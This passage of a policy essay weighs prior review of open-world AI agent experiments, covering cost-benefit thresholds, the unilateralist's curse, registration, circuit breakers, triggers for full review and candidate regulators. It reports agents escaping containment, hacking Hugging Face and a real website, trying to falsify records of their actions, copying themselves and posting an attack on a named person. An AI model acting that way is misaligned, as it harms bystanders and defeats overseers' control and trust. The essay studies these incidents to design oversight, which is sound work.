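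If the panel is faster and more accurate, review is worthwhile for much safer experiments. With f + d at 0.2, review of the release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about one in 245. If the panel could reduce f + d to 0.02, that threshold would fall to about one in 2,000.

The panel also has to be good at preventing harm. Even at a 1% chance of harm, review of the release fails the test if it prevents less than about a fifth of the expected damage. A panel could easily fall short if the danger is one nobody knows about. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a previously unknown software flaw. Reviewers would have been unlikely to find that flaw by reading a plan.

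The test counts a dollar lost by a bystander the same as a dollar gained by the experimenter. Bystanders who never agreed to take part could reasonably object to that, even if total gains exceed total losses. A regulator could give harm to bystanders double weight, which would halve the minimum chance of harm at which review is worth its cost.

### Ten groups and one mistake

Suppose ten groups are each considering the same harmful experiment, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it as worthwhile. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With fifty groups, that chance rises to about 92%.

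Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each group wants to do good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone, so a harmful action can go ahead even if no one is selfish or reckless. They give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have imported them earlier, but it took only one person, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

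The curse matters most when a single run could harm everyone, for example by releasing an agent that copies itself across the internet. It matters less for unwanted emails, since each group's agents bother only the people they write to. It is also weaker if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, the chance that at least one proceeded would be closer to 5% than to 40%, although several might then proceed at once.

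Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence before deciding, or vote and abide by the result. A group that can't consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, each group should require an estimated benefit of about half the typical error in its estimates if there are two groups, and as large as the typical error if there are four.

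Prior review is another remedy, because a harmful experiment then goes ahead only if both the experimenters and a reviewer misjudge it. If the reviewer also has a 5% chance of misjudging it, independently of the experimenters, each group's chance of going ahead falls to 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the ten groups proceeds falls from 40% to about 2.5%. This benefit disappears if a group can take a rejected plan to one reviewer after another until somebody approves it.

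The curse can also block good experiments. If five reviewers each have a 5% chance of misjudging a good experiment as harmful, and any of them can veto it, they will block it about 23% of the time. In the riskier release described earlier, those refusals alone would cost more than $1 million in lost information. A majority vote avoids most of these refusals, since at least three of the five reviewers would have to make the same mistake.

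*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history is full of people who were right to defy the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, including that their rule might have done more harm than good in the past, when other pressures already discouraged people from acting alone. Some readers of the post replied that modern technology can do irreversible damage; others doubted that the present is so different. One reader's suggestion, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," is a reasonable compromise for agent experiments. Researchers can publish an unpopular theory about agents without asking anyone, but should get a second opinion before releasing the agents among strangers.

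### Nobody knows the odds

The test needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one. Even biologists with decades of accident records disagreed greatly about the risk from one laboratory. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) also mentions the difficulty of quantifying every uncertainty, although its field, public health, has far more data.

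But a reviewer only needs to know whether the chance of harm, p, is above or below a threshold, which is one in 245 for the internet-wide release. Sometimes that will be obvious, for instance if the agents can only write to ten volunteers, but often it won't be. The incident rates from Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, fall on opposite sides of one in 245, although neither is a direct estimate of p. The chance of harm depends heavily on the set-up, and a reviewer can check for missing safety filters or open internet access without estimating any probability.

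### Slow panels and experiments that move elsewhere

AI companies release new models every few months, so a panel that takes half a year may approve an experiment on a model that nobody uses any more. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large medical study in which a central ethics board's approval came a median of 216 days after the kickoff call, though that probably includes the researchers' own preparation. A similar wait would ruin many agent experiments. If a model is worth studying for six months and each day of study is equally valuable, a 30-day wait loses about a sixth of the value and a 216-day wait loses all of it.

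Reviews can be faster. British ethics committees must give an opinion within 60 days and consistently do, according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval*. The EU AI Act sets a stricter deadline for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow silent approval. This prevents an idle authority from holding up research, but it also lets a dangerous test go ahead if the authority is too busy to review it in time. The riskiest agent experiments should therefore require explicit approval.

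A quick, rough review may also be better than a slow, thorough one. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared ways of testing chemicals for toxicity and found that a test's speed had a large effect on its value, even when the faster test left more uncertainty. A panel could save more time by approving limits instead of a particular model. For example, it might allow up to fifty messages a day to people who have agreed to receive them, and let the researchers switch to a newer model once they have repeated the contained stage.

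Delay can also push research elsewhere. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, the head of a private research firm recalled at least three potential foreign partners who had recently backed out because ethics review took so long. Agent experiments are easier to move than medical ones because they need no hospital or local patients. An experimenter could also avoid review by calling the experiment a product.

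An experiment that evades review also avoids the delay and fees, so evasion alone makes review less useful but not harmful. Review becomes harmful if it drives experimenters to a more dangerous setting, such as a product with many more users and less careful records. Applying the same rule to risky product launches would remove much of the incentive to move there. Experimenters could also move abroad. The EU AI Act regulates tests according to where they take place, and requires a foreign company that tests in the EU to appoint a legal representative there. That approach makes sense for agents because their effects may be felt far from the laboratory. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national rules can recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries, because the most permissive country decides what goes ahead.

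### Ignorance has victims too

People also suffer when researchers learn things too late. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that slow ethics boards deprive dying patients of treatments, and that patients should have more say over whether to join a trial. One critic replied that there was "no evidence" of such delays, but that is hard to reconcile with the 216-day figure.

For agents, the comparison is strongest when millions of people already use a system with an undiscovered flaw. If an experiment would reveal the flaw and the company would fix it, each month of delay exposes those people to it for another month. The test counts this loss through d and V, and the loss may be large enough to justify going ahead without a full review.

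A dying patient who joins a trial accepts the risk in the hope of a personal benefit, while someone whose inbox fills with messages from an experiment has made no such choice. The argument for letting patients decide therefore supports quick approval for experiments on volunteers, but it doesn't justify letting researchers accept risks on behalf of strangers.

### Cheaper tools

Several other tools cost less than a panel, and some of them would make a panel unnecessary.

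**Registration** means that researchers record their plan before they start. Vaccaro proposes a form that records the exact model version, the full text of the prompts and the number of versions already tried. The form is meant to make results more credible, and so more informative, but it doesn't directly protect bystanders. A safety version could also record whom the agents may contact and who can switch them off. The EU already requires providers to register real-world tests of high-risk systems. If other researchers could see the register, a group might also learn that others had considered its experiment and decided against it. That would help with the unilateralist's curse, though registration can't stop a group that is determined to proceed.

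**Staged release** limits how much harm a mistake can do. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) recommends trying medical agents in real clinics for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before any wider rollout. The EU likewise limits real-world tests to six months, extendable once by another six. *Article 60a* of its AI Act, added in 2026, lets member states allow such tests for more kinds of AI-enabled products. However, *Article 61* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires test subjects to give informed consent beforehand. Researchers can get that from clinic patients, but not from strangers whom the agents haven't chosen yet.

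An early stage can take very little work. The code released with *Agent Meltdowns* has outside connections switched off by default and targets the researchers' own websites, so anyone who repeats the experiment starts from a safer set-up. But an early stage may not answer the main question. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) points out that a "shadow run", in which nobody acts on the system's output, can reveal errors but not how valuable the system would be in use. A shadow run of an email experiment could show what the agents would write, but not how strangers would respond.

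**Monitoring with stop conditions** limits the damage once an experiment is running. Reid and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers", which are automatic limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it spends. These limits work even if nobody is watching. AI Village's agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and a limit of five a day for the whole group would have cut that to 70. But Reid and colleagues warn that suitable limits are hard to choose, and a limit on quantity can't prevent harm from a single message.

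Incident reporting helps people estimate the risk of later experiments, but it comes too late for the first victims. Arnold and Llerena examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack on Hugging Face met all the conditions of the fourth category. According to Cotra's later account, the agents tried to falsify records of their actions. This strengthens the case that they deceived their developer, but it doesn't settle whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

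They recommend requiring companies to report surprising behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and making sure the reports reach officials who can act on them. They also warn that a company may stop looking for problems if it has to report only the ones it finds. A review scheme could have the same effect if it penalised researchers for admitting uncertainty about their agents.

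Liability gives experimenters a financial reason to avoid harming others, if victims can trace the harm to them. Even then, a student who causes $500 million in damage can't pay for it. Liability also doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because an experimenter who believes an experiment is safe won't expect to be sued.

Registration and automatic limits would probably be enough for the small supervised study. They protect much less well against an experiment that could do irreversible damage in its first hour, and a panel is most useful for experiments of that kind.

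### What should trigger a full review

Nobody can estimate p reliably, so a rule could instead be based on features that make serious harm more likely, larger or harder to stop. The list below draws on the incidents of 2026 and the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend. No regulator appears to have adopted it.

| Feature | What might count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended internet access | Agents can write to any address or post on any site | Nobody can identify the bystanders in advance |
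| Reduced safeguards | Researchers switch off safety filters | Agents may do things that the public version would refuse to do |
| Self-copying | Agents can rent servers and start copies of themselves there | The copies may outlast the experiment |
| Scale | Hundreds of agents can read one another's messages | One agent's mistake can spread to many others |
| No reliable way to stop | Agents run on machines that the researchers don't control | Harm continues even after somebody notices it |

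Requiring a full review for any one of these features would cover too many experiments, since many ordinary agents have internet access. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* deals with a similar problem by combining scores for control and consequences, while letting certain serious concerns restrict a pilot by themselves. A rule for agent experiments could likewise require a full review if an experiment involves self-copying, lacks a reliable way to stop, or has any two of the other three features.

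Under this rule, OpenAI's July test would have needed a full review, because the researchers were running more than a thousand agents with safety filters switched off. The UK AI Security Institute's test would have needed one too, because it combined internet access with reduced safeguards. AI Village's ten thank-you agents had only internet access, so registration and a limit on emails would have sufficed. The threshold for scale is somewhat arbitrary, and a regulator might start at a hundred agents and adjust the number as incident reports come in.

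Researchers should have to demonstrate the off switch, not only describe it. They could start the agents in a closed environment, stop them without warning, and check that every process has ended and that the agents' passwords no longer work. Reid and colleagues also recommend having testers act as the agent and try to break out of its restrictions. Both exercises can show a team where its controls fail before the experiment involves strangers.

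The rule would still have missed the agent that posted an attack on Scott Shambaugh, because it had only ordinary internet access and its operator could switch it off. Sending every such agent to a $20,000 review would clearly not be worth the cost. Requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual would have taken almost no effort, and the operator would have seen the attack before it went online.

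## Who should approve an experiment

A reviewer of agent experiments needs enough technical knowledge to see how a plan could fail, and no stake in the decision. The reviewer must also decide before the model is out of date, have authority over the people likely to run dangerous experiments, and be able to stop a run that goes wrong. University ethics boards, AI companies and governments each meet some of these requirements.

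### University ethics boards

American universities call their ethics boards institutional review boards. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A board can refuse a study, demand changes, or suspend a study that has caused its subjects unexpected serious harm. It has power over the university's own researchers and little reason to please an AI company.

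An institutional review board's authority covers only research on human subjects, and under the Common Rule a person is a subject only if researchers obtain information about them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, a few code contributions with deliberately hidden flaws to see whether anyone would catch them. The researchers described this as a study of the Linux code review process, not of the reviewers, and the university's board determined that it was not human research. Many of the maintainers felt they had been experimented on. In April 2021 a leading maintainer barred the whole university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Researchers who had a hundred agents submit flawed code could probably also describe their work to a board as a study of the review process.

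A board may also have no experiment to review if a company runs it. In 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts almost 700,000 of its users saw. Cornell University's board decided it did not need to review the study, because the Cornell researcher involved had seen only the results. A university could likewise analyse the logs of a company's agents even though no board had considered the people those agents wrote to.

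Federal rules also limit what a board may weigh. It compares the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but it should ignore the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", for which the rule gives the example of effects on public policy. This restriction is useful because it stops a board from blocking a study whose findings might lead somewhere its members dislike. But some of the main risks of agent research are long-range effects of this kind. A board reviewing *Mind Viruses* could not have counted the risk that somebody would later use the published code to attack other people's agents.

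The government could widen the definition of a research subject to include bystanders. That would send many more studies to review boards, which can already take months. Board members mostly know medicine, psychology or the law. Boards may invite outside experts, but few people know both research ethics and how to contain an agent.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their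 earlier posts, so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

An ethics committee at the university had considered the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules in full. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not. The moderators said the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. None of this violated a binding condition, because the committee could only give advice.

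The moderators learned of the experiment after it had ended, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators told the forum's members on April 26, 2025, and also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first declined to oppose publication, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit announced that it would take legal steps, the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said that researchers would have to consult online communities before experimenting on them.

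A draft of the paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the test, since people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine. They also said that one of them had read every comment before it was posted. The comments got more checking than AI Village's thank-you emails did, but whoever read them saw the false identities and approved them anyway.

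The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without secretly arguing with anybody. A downloaded copy can't show whether a real person would change their mind during a real argument. But a regulator worried about AI persuasion needs to know roughly how persuasive the models are, and an exact success rate on one forum adds little to that.

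The Zurich committee saw the main problems months before the first comment appeared. It needed binding authority and a rule requiring another review if the design changed. An American board would have had that authority but might still have approved the study, because federal rules let a board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. The university and the moderators disagreed about whether the risk was minimal, and only the university had a say before the study began.

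The Zurich accounts did not work together, so a rule limited to agent collectives would not have covered them either.

### Tying review to money

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review partly to cover harms to society that ordinary ethics boards leave out. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI can't receive the money until they complete the review. They write a short statement about how the project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines responds, and can ask for further changes before it allows the grant to be paid.

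In 2021, Michael Bernstein and other Stanford researchers described the first year of the review process they had designed. The panel considered 41 proposals, and most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use, and who was represented in the data. In a survey of the reviewed researchers, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Politeness toward a panel that controls grants may have affected their answers, but it explains the 58% less well, because those researchers were admitting that their original plan needed work.

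Stanford later extended the review to some of its other grant programmes. This kind of review has one advantage for agent research, because the panel can consider harm to anyone, not just research subjects. It has the same weakness as P3CO, because groups with other funding don't have to apply. A month of agent experiments can cost so little that many groups won't need a grant.

### The companies that supply the models

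AI companies know their models better than anyone else. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can refuse a request or close an account within minutes. Its usage rules already forbid activities like spam and unauthorised hacking, and they apply to students and anonymous hobbyists as well as laboratories.

Companies can also stop their own work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended many research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. No law required this. Under the framework that OpenAI is rewriting, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the decision to stop belongs to management, who would also lose from stopping.

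Outside testers who want a model without the safety filters most users get have to ask the company, which gives it a natural point at which to review the experiment. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outside testers' experiments with its models had reached real systems, and promised to review within weeks how it handles such tests. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, judges requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

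One of those incidents shows how useful a quick check could be. Irregular, a security company, had told OpenAI's models to attack a fictional target in a test that was meant to be cut off from the internet. The internet connection was left open by mistake, and the target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. A reviewer could have found the match in seconds by looking up the name.

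OpenAI does not appear to have published the rules that came out of this review. Its later public announcements mostly concerned outside assessment of OpenAI rather than its own review of outsiders' plans. In September it set out four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company under protocols that cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

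Many researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot did not meet the promise, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, and approved of the four choices.

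These disputes are about conflicts of interest, which are the main reason not to leave approval to companies. A company could reject a test that might embarrass it, or approve one that might help it sell a product. It also has some control over what the public learns. OpenAI says it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review is reasonable because a report might reveal an unrepaired security hole, but it also lets the company see criticism first and influence when it is published.

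A company can act at once only if it knows what is happening, which limits the argument for company control that nobody else can act as quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which began on July 25, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. By OpenAI's account, the institute told the company on August 3, six days after the detection. The institute stopped the experiment, and OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, played no part in stopping it.

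In that test, models from two companies affected each other. OpenAI's model found and used an access key that the other company's agent had left in public view. Each company could have reviewed its own model's part in the test without considering this possibility, so somebody has to review the whole plan for an experiment that mixes models.

Company rules can also hinder the people an experiment harms. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and it had to use a Chinese model that anyone can download. Companies cannot control such downloadable models at all.

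Companies now decide both whether to start a risky run and whether to stop it. It would make sense to give the first decision to someone without a stake in the result. The company should have to stop a run when someone reports a danger, because it can do so fastest.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal approval procedure for open-world experiments. A national market surveillance authority must approve the provider's plan before a real-world test of a high-risk system starts, though the authority's silence can count as approval. The provider must also register the test, get the subjects' consent and keep to a time limit.

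Several of the Act's other conditions would suit agent experiments. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system recommends or decides. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The authority can inspect the test without warning, order changes to it, or end it. The Act also leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require, so a university would need ethics approval as well as the authority's.

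This authority is independent of the companies, has a deadline and can stop a run, but its reach is too narrow. The high-risk categories include hiring, education, access to credit and public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. The procedure would cover a company's agents for screening job applicants. It would usually not cover general-purpose agents that email charities or contribute to open-source software, even if they caused more trouble. The 2026 amendment that opened real-world tests to more AI-enabled products doesn't fill this gap, because a research group's agents are often not a product.

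The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university group that builds its own agents purely to study them could claim this exemption. The exemption protects academic freedom, but bystanders can get the same unwanted messages from exempt agents as from any others.

Informed consent is the hardest condition to adapt. The Act lets police test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that the test doesn't harm the subjects and the police delete the personal data afterwards. A similar exception for experiments with unknown bystanders would need strict limits on what the agents could do to them, or it would permit most of what the consent rule is meant to prevent.

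### The United States

Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Neither appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the other bill as in committee. Even if they clear committee, they may not get a floor vote. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

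The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that only very large projects reach. Those with enough revenue and AI spending would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by a private, government-licensed "independent verification organization".

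Parts of the bill do apply to experiments. The plan must cover a company's decisions about using a model internally, as well as releasing it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary found the risk again. A verification organisation that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

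But a risk counts as catastrophic under the bill only if it is a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm recorded in the 2026 incidents was far below that, although a regulator might have argued that it could have been worse. The bill also requires developers to report on a new model when they deploy it, but giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A university that runs a thousand agents on somebody else's model has no duties under the parts of the bill that concern developers, because it didn't train the model.

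Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, thought it took containment for granted and hoped to add explicit containment rules after the Hugging Face attack. Such rules would govern tests directly, but they would set standards for how to contain a model and would not by themselves require anyone's approval for an experiment.

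The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, slow them, or cut off a particular account. The government could order providers to use this ability after a serious incident. Officials could then end an open-world experiment quickly by having the experimenter's account suspended, without affecting anyone else.

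The bill doesn't cover most experiments. It allows an order only after an incident, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, so an attack on a real company might not be excluded as red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face happened during a structured test and was not an incident. The text that Representative Ted Lieu's office published is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. Lieu still cited the hacks as a reason to pass the bill within the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

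The bill also exempts organisations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university would rarely meet the $500 million revenue threshold anyway.

**The White House framework.** In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least for national security. The White House then drew up a framework for checking models before release but did not publish it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that companies saw the final text at a meeting in early August and could not photograph it. People familiar with the process told Axios that it was still unclear who would review the models or which models the framework covered.

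A framework for release decisions may not apply to an experiment that takes place before release, or to one that uses a model already on sale. An experimenter can't check this without the framework's text. State laws don't fill the gap, because those in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

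OpenAI has proposed that a federal centre be required to evaluate new models before release. In a critique of that proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the centre could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The check would then depend on the centre having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. An approval body for experiments would face the same staffing problem, and would probably receive many more applications, since companies run far more experiments than they release models.

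### Designing an independent body

None of these candidates meets all five requirements:

| Candidate | Competence on agents | Independence | Speed | Reach | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Usually low | High, except towards its own university | Often months | Its own researchers, if they study people | Yes, within the university |
| AI company | High | Low | Minutes, once it knows | Anyone who uses its servers | Yes |
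| EU market authority | Varies by country | High | 30 days | High-risk systems only | Yes |
| US Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act | Would have to hire | High | Fast in an emergency | Developers of the largest models | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

Another option is an outside panel like the ITPRB, which reviews borderline pathogen research, but the ITPRB's influence comes from federal research money, which few agent experiments need. No government appears to have proposed an equivalent for agents, so the design below combines parts of existing schemes.

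A law could require anyone running certain dangerous experiments to get approval first, as the EU does for releases of genetically modified organisms. This is the only option that covers companies, universities and hobbyists, but legislators would have to pass it, and police would have trouble finding hobbyists who run experiments on rented servers.

Controlling access to models could achieve much of the same result sooner. Companies could agree, or a law could require them, to switch off safety filters for an outside tester only after the body had approved the tester's plan. The tester would then have a practical reason to apply, and the company would no longer have to judge the plan alone. This wouldn't affect experiments on models with their filters on, but most of those don't need a full review. It also wouldn't affect experiments on downloadable models.

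Insurers could refuse to cover an unapproved experiment, and journals could refuse to publish it, but these are weaker ways to enforce approval. The Zurich researchers lost their publication only after the experiment was over, so journals would have to make the threat clear beforehand for it to deter anyone. It wouldn't deter a company that wants the results for its own use.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private organisations as verifiers, which can hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government office can. The bill would require them to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep its clients has reason to be lenient. A body overseeing experiments could avoid this by assigning reviewers itself and paying them from a fee on all applicants. Assigning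 reviewers would also stop a group from taking a rejected plan to another reviewer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve any private assessors and keep the authority to act when they fail. That authority matters even more for experiments in progress, because a private reviewer that withdraws its approval can't force anyone to shut the experiment down.

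Penalties for reviewers also need care. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill contains no similar penalty for a verifier that is too strict. A reviewer who is penalised only for leniency will tend to refuse good experiments, and those refusals lose information that could have protected people. The review body could counter this by publishing its refusals along with its approvals, and by having a second group of reviewers recheck a sample of both.

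Applicants also need to be able to admit problems. Timothy Laseter, who teaches business operations at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome of incident-reporting rules would be companies hiding weaknesses because they feared punishment or unwarranted shutdowns. If a team writes in its application that it doesn't know whether its agents can reach the internet, the reviewer should ask for a test instead of automatically rejecting the experiment.

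A review panel of seven could include two security engineers who have tried to break out of closed environments, a researcher who has run groups of agents, a specialist in experimental design, a lawyer, and two people who represent bystanders. The engineers and the researcher could have caught the open connection and the clashing domain name in Irregular's test. The specialist in experimental design would ask whether a contained version of the experiment could answer the same question. Many of the best engineers work for AI companies, so the panel would need rules about recent employers, and members would have to leave the room when their former employer applied.

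**How could bystanders have a say?** Nobody can ask the people an agent will email for their views before the agent has chosen them. American medical researchers face a similar problem when they test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who can't consent. Federal rules require these researchers to consult the community where the study will take place, and to announce the study publicly before it starts and after it ends. The rules also require that the treatment might directly benefit the patient. A stranger who gets an agent's email has no such prospect, so consultation is a weaker justification for involving them.

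The groups that agents bother are fairly predictable, even if the individuals aren't. So far they have included open-source maintainers, charities, journalists and members of online forums. The review body could keep a list of volunteers from each group and pick two at random for every full review. The volunteers might object to things that engineers overlook, such as being thanked by a machine. If an experiment targets a single community, as the Zurich one did, its moderators should be able to refuse on its behalf.

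Giving every bystander representative a veto would go too far, because it would block many good experiments, just as giving five reviewers a veto each does. The representatives could instead impose conditions. They could require each message to identify the sender as an AI agent and name a human contact, and require experimenters to stop all their agents from contacting anyone who asks them to stop. Guido van Rossum's one-word reply to AI Village would then have been guaranteed to end the messages from its agents.

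### One approval or several levels

A single body that approved every open-world experiment would be simple but slow. Nobody could choose a lenient reviewer or put an experiment in the wrong category, and the reviewers would see the whole field. But if researchers planned 1,000 experiments a year and a proper review took 20 hours (both numbers are invented), the reviews would take 20,000 hours a year, or about twelve people working full time. Most of that time would go to experiments that could cause little harm beyond annoyance.

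A tiered scheme would match the review to the hazard:

| Level | Typical experiment | Who decides | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents in a closed environment, without any feature that suggests serious harm | The research team | Test the containment and the off switch |
| 2 | A few ordinary agents that can contact outsiders | The research team, on a public register | Set automatic limits and name a contact |
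| 3 | Agents that deceive people or target one community | An ethics board, with bystander representatives | Consult the community; resubmit after any change of design |
| 4 | Any experiment that meets the triggers for full review | The independent body | Obtain explicit approval; the model's supplier keeps access ready to cut |

A team that can't tell which level applies should use the higher one. A level 1 experiment would move to level 4 if it involved, say, hundreds of linked agents with their safety filters off, even in an environment its designers believed was closed.

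If 900 of the 1,000 experiments need only a 15-minute check of the register entry, 80 need five hours of review and 20 need forty, the total falls to 1,425 hours, less than one person's working year. The 20 most dangerous plans also get twice as much review time as under the single system.

Researchers would choose their own level, which is the weak point. P3CO had a similar problem, since NIH decided which proposals to refer and nobody outside NIH checked the rest. The independent body could audit 90 randomly chosen entries from the lower levels each year, which would add 270 hours of work at three hours each. Auditing one entry in ten won't catch most false entries, so there needs to be a penalty that people would notice, such as losing access for a year to models with lowered safeguards. Honest mistakes should lead only to a correction, or researchers will stop asking for advice.

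A tiered scheme also needs a rule for experiments that change while they run. The Zurich researchers changed their arguments after the committee had seen the plan, and CRUX's single agent created its own helpers. A team should have to pause and recheck the experiment's level whenever it or its agents add a tool, a model or a new group of people to contact.

An anonymous operator, such as the one behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, would probably not register. If the agent uses a company's model, the company can still close the account after a complaint. Companies should therefore have a complaints address that bystanders can find and a deadline for answering. If the agent runs on a downloaded model, a bystander's best hope is to complain to the site where the agent posts or the firm that rents out the server.
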